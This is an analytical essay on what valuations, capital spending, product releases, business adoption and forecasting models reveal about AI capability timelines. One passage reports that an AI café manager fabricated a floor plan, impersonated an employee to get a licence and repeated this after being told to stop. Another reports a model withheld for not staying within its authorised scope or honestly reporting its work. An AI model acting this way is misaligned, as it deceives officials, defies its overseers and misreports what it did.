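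The overall level of the valuation is more informative. PitchBook calculated that to justify an earlier valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need between $345 billion and $450 billion of revenue in 2030, with gross margins of 40 to 50 percent. That requires growth of about 50 percent a year from the October run rate. Growth of 4.1-fold a year would take Anthropic's annual revenue past $10 trillion by 2030. Even at $2 trillion, about twice the valuation PitchBook analysed, investors were valuing Anthropic as a very successful company whose growth would soon slow.

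Investors may still have thought AGI was possible. A share price averages over many possible futures, including some in which Anthropic fails, governments limit its profits, or AGI arrives but benefits a competitor. The price is good evidence that investors were not counting on Anthropic's revenue growing at its 2026 pace until the end of the decade, but much weaker evidence about what its models will be able to do by then.

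### Capital spending as a bet and a cause

Sarma and colleagues describe capital investment as an informed bet by people who stand to lose money. Wiblin estimates that the roughly $600 billion of AI investment in 2026 would need about the same amount in annual revenue to earn a good return, because chips wear out or become obsolete. That revenue would be more than four times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Companies that spend this much must think a large increase in revenue is at least plausible.

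AI companies' willingness to spend doesn't show how likely they think success is. A 20 percent chance of an enormous profit can justify a large investment, and a company may also invest because it fears falling behind. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan in the S-1 is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. Such a company has reason to keep buying chips even if it doubts that the plan will work soon.

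The timing of the payments better indicates how firm the bet is. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal. Only $69.8 billion of this is due within twelve months, which is less than Anthropic's October revenue run rate, so present sales would roughly cover it. Paying the remaining $826 billion depends on further growth or outside funding.

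Some of the funding comes from companies that profit when Anthropic expands. The chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, along with Alphabet and Microsoft, took part in a $26 billion private sale of shares alongside the public offering. A supplier may invest in a customer to secure orders, so its money is less independent evidence about AI than the same amount from an investor that isn't a supplier.

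Capital spending also helps cause the progress that investors expect. More chips allow developers to train larger models and run more experiments, better models bring in more revenue, and revenue pays for more chips. Weak revenue can likewise reduce chip purchases and slow progress. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom implied about $1.3 trillion of spending within a decade, and warned that OpenAI would have to scale back its plans if revenue fell short. Several earlier technology booms ended because the benefits came too slowly to repay the debt, even though the technology worked.

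A forecaster can therefore use data on chip orders and construction to estimate the computing power available over the next two or three years, and put that estimate into a research forecast such as Davidson's or a projection of the ECI. Citing the same spending again as separate market evidence that AGI is near would count it twice.

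## What product releases and business adoption show about capability

A major product release gets far more public attention than a new benchmark score but is often worse evidence of what AI can do. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many journalists concluded that AI progress was slowing. Measurements of the model did not support that conclusion, and by December programmers were leaving whole projects to AI agents.

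### How the press read GPT-5

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects some of the reactions. New Scientist wrote that the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. The computer scientist Cal Newport made a fuller case in the New Yorker. His summary of that article, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, traces the problem to a change in how companies improved their models.

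GPT-3 and GPT-4 outperformed their predecessors mainly because OpenAI trained larger models on more text, a stage called pretraining. After GPT-4, this approach brought smaller gains, so companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport expected post-training to raise scores on selected benchmarks without greatly improving practical ability. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Newport that he had not heard many companies describe the 2025 models as much more useful than the 2024 ones.

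OpenAI also handled the launch badly. It withdrew its older models without warning, and within days more than 4,000 users had signed a petition to get one of them back. GPT-5 was several models under one name, with a router that sent each question to one of them. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that the router was broken at first, and that many people judged GPT-5 by its fast version when they should have judged the one that reasons at length. These mistakes affected people's opinion of the product but not the capability of the best model.

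### What the measurements showed

Epoch AI compared GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 by METR's time horizon. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The second jump was smaller, but it took 29 months instead of 34. The horizon therefore doubled every 6.6 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and every 6.2 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so by this measure growth did not slow.

The best-known benchmarks gave a different impression because GPT-4 had left little room for improvement on them. When Obsolete asked New Scientist's reporter which tests he had in mind, he named MMLU and HumanEval. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 had scored 44 percent and GPT-4 86 percent, and GPT-5 added only a few of the 14 points that remained. On HumanEval, a coding test, the three models scored 0, 67 and 93 percent. There was more room on harder tests such as SWE-bench Verified, which uses problems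 from real software projects. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8 percent of those problems, and GPT-5 solved 65 percent.

People who defend GPT-5 can pick convenient tests too. For its comparison of benchmark scores, Epoch AI chose well-known tests on which the earlier model had scored poorly, and it acknowledged that such comparisons are subjective.

Many of the gains since GPT-4 had also reached users in other models before GPT-5 was released in August 2025. Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. That year included o1 and o3, OpenAI's first two generations of reasoning models. Reviewers who compared GPT-5 with o3, or with a rival's model from the previous month, saw only a small improvement because they were measuring just a few months of progress.

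### How forecasters updated

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lengthened his timelines in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 percent to about 15 percent, and by the start of 2033 from 50 percent to 45 percent.

His reasons had more to do with the whole year than with the release. In January he had thought very fast progress plausible, perhaps with a 50 percent time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days during 2025, faster than before, but a single jump with o3 could explain the difference. He expected them to double about every 170 days from then on. Horizons would have to double every 96 days for AI to do month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability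 by the start of 2028. He gave that a probability of about 25 percent, and he thought that automating even the engineering part of AI research would probably take more than another year.

A reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model. The worry seems misplaced, since his argument relied on a trend and on what he had expected beforehand, and would have been much the same if OpenAI had called the model o4. He also saw that steady growth supports extrapolating further into the future, which may be why his estimate for 2033 barely moved.

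This update was soon too pessimistic about the short run. On METR's revised test, GPT-5's horizon was about three and a half hours. With a doubling time of 170 days, the best model would have reached about seven and a half hours six months later, when Claude Opus 4.6 was released, but METR measured 12 hours. Both measurements are very uncertain, but the result is closer to what Greenblatt expected in January than to his revised view.

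### What decides when a model comes out

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a commercial reason for GPT-5's modest size. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he said the company could have made another giant model, but was so short of chips that it would have had to disappoint many people who wanted to use it. OpenAI therefore built a smart model that was cheap to run. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, similarly argues that people expected AGI, but OpenAI needed something cheap enough for everyone who uses ChatGPT. GPT-5 was therefore evidence of what OpenAI could offer a very large number of people, not of the best model it could train.

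Companies also choose what to call their models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best scores on some of the hardest mathematics, programming and science tests by more than ten percentage points. Obsolete suggests that o3 would have seemed to deserve the name GPT-5 more than the model that received it the following August. If OpenAI had called o3 GPT-5, journalists would probably have reported a great leap in December and a routine update in August, even with the same models and dates.

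Competition can speed up a release or delay it. Companies that expect a rival to overtake them within weeks release small improvements as soon as they have them. But Mowshowitz points out that a company with an exceptional coding model and plenty of money may prefer to keep it private. Rivals could use a released model for their own research and train their models on its output. Forecasters will most need a good guide to capability if AI becomes very good at AI research, but companies will then have stronger reasons for secrecy, so releases will be a worse guide.

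Safety decisions stopped or delayed some model releases in 2026. On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*, the model was better than its predecessors in some respects but did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what work it had done. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model in April because it was so good at finding software flaws, and released a more tightly restricted version in June.

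OpenAI's delay was short. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. By OpenAI's own figures, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI presents it mainly as a better and cheaper tool for work.

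The 2026 cases give some idea of how far the public lags behind the companies.

| Model | First public evidence of it | What the public could use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | A restricted version, in June | About two months |
| Internal version of GPT-6 Astra | August 1 | GPT-6 Astra, from early September | About one month |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17 | Seven weeks |
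| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 8 | Nothing by November 29 | Almost 12 weeks so far |

These are minimum delays, because a model exists for some time before anyone outside the company hears of it. The table also leaves out models that companies never mentioned.

A steady delay in releasing models hardly affects a forecast several years ahead. If time horizons double every four months and the public gets each model two months late, the best public horizon is about 30 percent shorter than the best private one, but both grow at the same rate. A changing delay is more misleading. If it grew from one month to seven over a year, the public would see only six months of progress in that year, and a forecaster who followed releases would think that the rate of progress had halved.

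In 2022 and 2023, by contrast, product releases seem to have made research progress look faster than it was. Obsolete notes that OpenAI based ChatGPT on technology that was nearly a year old, although it already had a far more capable model. GPT-4 followed within four months, so users saw a long stretch of progress in one winter. Many of them later compared GPT-5 with that leap.

### Models that only their developers can use

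Forecasters can try to judge capabilities before release by following what companies announce about unreleased models. In July 2025, weeks before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. *OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* noted that this model was not the forthcoming GPT-5. People who took GPT-5 as the limit of OpenAI's abilities in August overlooked an already announced model that was better at mathematics.

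The programmer Simon Willison keeps a record of such announcements. He quotes a researcher who says that people at the leading companies usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else. But the Olympiad result was so new that it surprised even many researchers at OpenAI.

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 was a more important result. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, among n points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only very slightly faster than n. OpenAI (2026) reported arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed positive δ, which refutes the conjecture however small δ is. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and a mathematician at Princeton later showed that δ can be 0.014.

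OpenAI got the result while testing a new general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Because OpenAI had not built the model for mathematics, the result is more relevant to forecasts of other abilities. About ten weeks later, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited an internal version of Astra with results on problems where mathematicians had made no progress on the main question for at least a decade. The paper gave readers about a month's notice of what GPT-6 Astra might be able to do.

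On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an unreleased internal model's solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model, covering 372 groups of related results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive version of ChatGPT.

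According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), OpenAI had to withdraw three of the manuscripts within two days, after experts found a significant error, and corrected others whose mistakes had invalidated their conclusions. About 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some of the unchecked proofs may contain serious errors. OpenAI had still not released the model at the end of November, although it had released GPT-6.2 Astra in the meantime.

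### What outsiders can check

A weakness of announcements about unreleased models is that the company decides what to announce. Announcements can also be wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI's vice president for science mistakenly wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Olson (2025) explains in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had only found answers that were already on the internet.

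This weakness is easiest to avoid in mathematics, because people can check a proof without access to the model, but checking is still harder than it sounds. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen and colleagues found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

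OpenAI's next major claim was even harder to assess. In late October it announced that a model had solved part of another famous problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. A committee of five physicists that OpenAI had assembled accepted the claim on November 10. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee published about a million lines of Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members did not claim to understand fully.

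A correct proof also doesn't show much of what a forecaster needs to know, such as how often the model succeeds and how much help it had. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI said in October that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups answered one problem, the success rate was about 9 percent.

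This figure is an improvement, since none was available before, but it is hard to interpret. OpenAI counted significant progress as well as full solutions. Several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the problems itself, which might well have favored problems suited to its methods. OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland recommends treating that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

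A better arrangement is for outsiders to set the problems. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that research mathematicians had written. It published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Because the list was fixed, the company could not pick its successes from a larger set afterwards.

Thousands of people try released products on their own work and soon find failures that the developer missed or did not mention. A forecaster can therefore treat what a released model does for its users as a fairly secure minimum for current AI capability. It was a mistake to treat GPT-5's performance as the maximum. Results from unreleased models are less certain, but they are often the best available evidence of what the next year's products will do.

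### Two arguments for a long wait

Once a company releases a model, other people have to find uses for it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this will take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but gradually.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages of AI progress: inventing better methods, developing useful products, and adoption and diffusion. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Factory owners needed almost forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because replacing a steam engine with a motor achieved little until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, especially where mistakes can hurt people.

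One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases when hospitals used it. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time a warning was of little use. A developer may discover mistakes like this only in real use, and each round of discovery and repair takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. By August 2024 about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it was involved in at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

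Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, also forecast a late date, but for different reasons, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He expected the full automation of remote work to take about twenty years, mainly because he thought AI lacked much of what such work requires. Models were already impressive at difficult reasoning but poor at things that most office workers do easily, such as keeping track of a long project. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines. Erdil also doubted that automated researchers could quickly develop the missing abilities, since they would need more computing power for their experiments.

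Both arguments imply slow economic change, but they have different consequences for a capability forecast. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about organisations, an Automated Coder could exist in 2028 and leave most workplaces unchanged for years. If Erdil is right, AI that can do an entire remote job will not exist in 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that benchmark scores measure practical ability, so their argument is not only about organisations.

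### What firms report

Business adoption of AI in the United States is rising steadily but is still far from universal. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), cites a Census Bureau survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, the share would not reach 50 percent until 2031.

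That is a rise of about a fifth, whereas the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled between the start of 2026 and August. Most of the extra money must therefore have come from somewhere other than new American business customers, most likely from heavier use by existing customers. A count of firms is good evidence of how widely AI has spread but poor evidence of how much work it does, because a shop that occasionally asks a chatbot for help counts the same as a bank with thousands of agents.

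Large firms are further ahead in adopting AI agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But only 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit. Firms may have had too little time to benefit from their agents, or the agents may not have been good enough to make a difference. The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations.

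Software development should show the effects of AI first, because it is the kind of work AI does best. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent. Software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not increase to match.

Simple arithmetic can account for much of the gap between coding and releases. A rise of 180 percent means 2.8 times as much coding. Suppose that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and that every other step towards a release takes as long as before. If coding used to take 36 percent of the total time, the number of releases rises by a factor of

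1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3,

which is the 30 percent increase in the study. Even instantaneous coding would raise the number of releases by only 56 percent. A faster coding tool then has less and less effect, and further gains depend on the other 64 percent of the work, which includes deciding what to build and checking that it works. The calculation leaves open whether AI is unable to do that work or developers have not yet let it try.

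Slow adoption by organisations does less to explain why downloads did not rise, since anyone can download a program. Few people may have wanted the additional releases. Users also have limited time for new software, so better programs could replace old ones without increasing total downloads.

Adoption can also make AI seem more capable than it is. Obsolete mentions a METR experiment that suggested AI tools may have slowed programmers down while making them think they were working faster. Programmers' desire to keep a tool is therefore weaker evidence of its usefulness than a measured increase in their output.

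### AI in charge of a business

Tests of complete jobs avoid some of these difficulties, because researchers can give an AI full control and see what happens. Wiblin compares several, ranging from doing well-defined office tasks to running real shops.

GDPval is OpenAI's collection of tidy, computer-based tasks from 44 professions, written by people with long experience in them. When OpenAI published it in September 2025, the best models beat human professionals about 40 percent of the time. By mid-2026, graders preferred the human answer to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5's less than 5 percent of the time. The later graders were AI models and may have rated AI work more highly than people would, but less than a year earlier AI graders had still rated the human work higher.

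In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation of a small business, a model starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. Models' final balances rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year. The benchmark's estimate for a good human player is more than $60,000, a level models would pass in about nine months if balances kept growing tenfold a year. However, the game rewards strange strategies, such as bargaining until suppliers sell their goods for almost nothing, so even a very high score would not mean that a model could run a real business.

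Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has put one AI manager in charge of a real café in Stockholm and another in charge of a real shop in San Francisco. The café's manager, Mona, hired two baristas and supervised them by text message, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. Most days it ordered the food and coffee in time.

Mona's mistakes were unlike those of most human managers. It invented the café's floor plan for the application to the police. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to get an alcohol licence, and when the company told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. It ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. After two months the café had sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000.

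The San Francisco shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Its manager, Luna, handled daily operations fairly well but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy.

Losing money in the first few months is a weak test of ability, since many cafés run by people also fail. A better test would be a comparison with inexperienced human managers who had the same premises and budget. Wiblin calls the café a partial success because it operates at all, and he thinks models have gone from failing catastrophically at such work to merely failing. His account dates from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and newer models might do better.

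AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that appeared that summer, gives models a month's worth of work in fields such as product management and business strategy. The models have to search through thousands of disorganised files and reconcile what different colleagues want. Fable was the best model on this test too, but it fully completed a task only about 3 percent of the time.

The figure makes the models look worse than they are, because one omission counts as failure. If each task had 20 independent requirements, a model that met each requirement 84 percent of the time would complete only 3 percent of tasks, while one that did so 97 percent of the time would complete 54 percent. The score could therefore stay close to zero for years and then rise very quickly, so forecasters would do better to follow the share of requirements that models meet.

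### Missing capability or slow organisations

In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel observed that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines had predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines had predicted. He thought the difference came from capabilities the models still lacked, and that slow diffusion was mostly an excuse.

He compares an AI to a new employee. Companies hire people all the time, although a newcomer needs months to learn the job and may be unsuitable. An AI with the abilities of a good employee could read all of a company's documents in minutes, and the company could copy it once it had learned the work. He argues that companies should therefore adopt such an AI faster than they hire people, so if they aren't using AI in place of staff, it probably can't do what staff do.

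The comparison is persuasive for work that anyone is allowed to do from a computer. It is weaker for medicine or law, where an employee needs a licence and can be held responsible for mistakes. It also tests only whether a model can replace a worker completely. A model that can do half of a job well may be very capable, but the employer has to divide the work differently before it saves any money, just as factories had to reorganise before they benefited from electric motors.

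Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to adoption. Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis that found that when AI succeeded at METR's tasks, it cost about 3 percent as much as paying a person. Companies that don't use AI for such tasks are passing up a large saving, unless checking the results costs more than the AI does.

The sudden adoption of coding agents in the winter of 2025–26 was close to a natural experiment, because the models changed in those weeks while programmers' employers and the law hardly did. Missing capability had therefore been the main obstacle for these programmers. But a programmer can try a new tool without asking many other people, so the episode is weaker evidence about hospitals and banks.

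Differences between test results also point to missing capability. Fable wins almost every comparison on GDPval's well-defined tasks but almost never finishes a whole task on AA-Briefcase, and no company's habits or rules affect either result. Andon Labs' businesses were new, so they had no old procedures to change and no managers who resisted AI. Slow reorganisation therefore cannot explain why Mona ordered the eggs.

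There is also evidence that organisations are slow to use what models can already do. Lambert believed in 2025 that developers were creating useful abilities faster than anyone was turning them into products, and that each release added to the backlog. If he was right, the benefits from a given model should keep growing for years after its release. Researchers could check this by tracking output per worker at companies that keep the same model. If output keeps rising during that time, organisations were the obstacle, but if it rises only once the companies switch to a better model, the obstacle was the old model's capability.

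Both obstacles are probably real, and their importance varies by kind of work. The evidence from programming matters most for forecasts of an Automated Coder. In programming, capability seems to have been the main limit on use until late 2025. The gap between coding and releases since then suggests that work other than coding has become the limit.

Forecasts of AI that can do entire jobs depend on whether models are improving at messy work as quickly as at well-defined tasks. Wiblin knows of no evaluation that can compare the two rates. If Andon Labs' businesses became profitable against human competitors, he would take that as a major sign that AGI was near. The company could learn more by running two similar shops, one that keeps the same model and improves its procedures, and another that keeps its procedures and receives each new model. If only the second shop began to make money, the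 model's capability had been what kept the first from doing so.

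## A forecasting model run on both kinds of evidence

Forecasters can also feed research and market evidence into a single model. The AI Futures Project did this in August 2026 to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off its human programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes three ways to estimate the date, using METR's time horizon, revenue, or *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead, and January 2030 for Eli Lifland.

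### Placing the milestone on a capability scale

The AI Futures Model measures capability by *effective compute*, the computation used to train a system, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of ability, a system trained with them counts as having twice the effective compute. The model assumes that the ECI rises by a fixed number of points whenever effective compute grows tenfold, so it can use either scale. In August it put the best AI system's score at 161 points and the growth in that score at 15 points a year.

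The model projects effective compute forward from trends in chips and human researchers, plus AI's contribution to AI research. Predicting a date for the Automated Coder also requires estimating the level at which it appears. If that level were 30 points above the August level and growth stayed constant, the date would be August 2028. Time horizons, uplift and revenue are different kinds of evidence about that level.

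| Evidence | What the authors extrapolate | What would mark the Automated Coder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of coding task that AI can complete | A horizon that nobody can state with confidence | Forecasters disagree about the shape of the trend |
| Coding uplift | Uplift minus 1 | An uplift of about 20 | Present uplift is hard to measure |
| Revenue | Annualized revenue of the leading AI developer | A guess at its revenue when the milestone arrives | Revenue also depends on margins and on the share of chips that serve customers |

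The original model used only time horizons. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo lowered the 80 percent horizon he required from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

The shape of the trend matters more. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of a little over an hour in February 2026, which has to double about eleven times to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. If each doubling took four months, the horizon would reach a working year in autumn 2029. If the first took four months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, it would do so in mid-2028. METR's measurements are too imprecise near the top of the range to show which trend is right.

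All three authors use a mixture of the methods but give uplift the most weight. They find it easier to say how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon or revenue it would have. They also expect uplift minus 1 to grow more nearly exponentially as effective compute increases, so the forecast depends less on guesses about how the trend will change. They concede that time horizons are easier to measure. Revenue is also easier to observe, but it measures coding ability less directly.

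### The uplift rule

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so uplift minus 1 is the gain. The authors' simple version of the method assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals. If U is the present uplift, A the uplift at the milestone, and d the doubling time, the wait is

d × log2((A − 1)/(U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. The table varies his inputs, always starting from mid-August 2026.

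| Present uplift | Uplift at the milestone | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 3.5 months | July 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 months | March 2030 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | September 2028 |

The threshold of 20 is a guess, but changing it has little effect on the forecast. The full model gives a median of 32, and using that instead delays the date by less than four months. The authors chose a lower number because the model doesn't account for the fact that a company can use AI even for coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than people. Present uplift matters more, since lowering it from 2 to 1.2 delays the date by a year.

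A reader of the post raised a deeper objection, that a speed-up of human programmers may not show that AI can work without them. If AI did 95 percent of all coding instantly and people had to do the remaining 5 percent, coding would go 20 times as fast but would still stop without human programmers.

The full model deals with this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that would eventually pass 100 percent, so at some level of capability no coding tasks are left for people. The authors consider it unrealistic that people would always stay better at some important coding tasks. They are probably right in the long run, but the assumption does not establish how long the last 5 percent will take. One of the model's parameters represents whether AI becomes able to do those tasks at about the same time or some take much longer, and a forecaster can hardly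 estimate it from uplift while most of the work still involves people.

Kokotajlo's own median is six months earlier than the simple rule's date. In the full model, the gain doubles faster as the Automated Coder approaches, and AI also speeds up the growth of effective compute. He subtracted another month because events seemed to be following his group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, at about 75 percent of its speed.

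### Measuring how much AI helps programmers

Estimates of present uplift vary widely. The lowest come from METR's experiments with open-source developers. In early 2025, developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI. In a follow-up with late-2025 tools, METR (2026) estimated that developers returning from the first experiment took 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 percent less. These reductions correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, and both confidence intervals include no effect.

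METR believes the true speed-up was larger, because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment. Kokotajlo therefore treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound. The participants were also not engineers at AI companies, whose uplift the forecast needs.

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff give the high estimates. According to the AI Futures Project, staff who were heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool reported a median uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In April 2026, staff reported a geometric mean of 4 with Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo also considered Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7, which covered all the labour in AI research rather than coding alone, and settled on 2.

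Other evidence suggests that a figure near 2 is reasonable, but does not show that it is accurate. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much faster they worked with AI and, separately, how much more value they produced. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Value may have risen less than speed because people with faster tools take on work that was not worth doing before.

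Kwa (2026) started instead from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's total output. But AI-written code may well be longer than necessary, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

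Anthropic's surveys also supplied the doubling time. The gain rose from 0.25 to 3 in the seven months between them, or about 3.6 doublings, which would mean one every two months. But Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, so the calculation used the date when a model that good would normally have appeared, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because Lifland and Greenblatt both had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

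He argued that exaggeration by the staff would not spoil the estimate unless it had been getting worse. That holds if they exaggerate the gain by the same proportion each time. If the true gain is a third of what they report, it still rose twelvefold, from about 0.08 to 1. But the first survey selected heavy users and used a median, while the second used a geometric mean. Selecting heavy users probably raised the first figure and so made growth look slower. The geometric mean may have made growth look faster by giving more weight to a few very large answers.

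Self-reported productivity gains kept rising at a similar pace. The Indian Express reports that in October 2026, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. Going from 4 to 12 in six months means the gain doubled about every three months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave these polls little weight because staff had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company equally.

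### Linking revenue to the ECI

The simplest revenue forecasts extend a curve through time. The AI Futures Project instead fitted revenue to capability and found that the leading developer's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If R is revenue now and E the number of points gained, later revenue is

R × 10^(E/15).

Projecting revenue from capability has an advantage over extrapolating a revenue trend over time. If a chip shortage slows capability growth, projected revenue grows more slowly too, and if AI speeds up research, projected revenue grows faster.

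At 15 ECI points a year, the fitted relationship implies that revenue grows tenfold annually, as Anthropic's had for several years. The authors instead used a median of five- to sevenfold because they expected growth to slow soon. Some past growth had come from sources other than capability, and even without those sources the relationship might not stay exponential. In effect, they assumed that a tenfold rise in revenue would now require 18 to 21 ECI points rather than 15.

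Suppose, for illustration, that the Automated Coder would arrive when the leading developer had revenue of $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $65 billion at the end of July 2026. It would reach $1 trillion in October 2027 if it grew tenfold a year, and in April 2028 if it grew fivefold a year. The slower rate delays the date by only about six months because even fivefold growth is extremely fast.

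Over the next three months, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annual rate of only 2.4-fold, much more slowly than the authors had assumed. Under their fitted relationship between capability and revenue, this suggests that capability was growing by about six ECI points a year, far below the 15 they had measured. But METR found in the same period that Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before.

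Several things can reconcile the two kinds of evidence. METR's measurements included unreleased models, which brought in no revenue, and OpenAI was winning back business. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #192* that growth picked up again after Claude Opus 5.5 came out. But over three months, revenue tracked capability too loosely to be of much use, and a forecaster who relied on it would have revised the date in the wrong direction if METR was right.

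### Whether agreement should raise confidence

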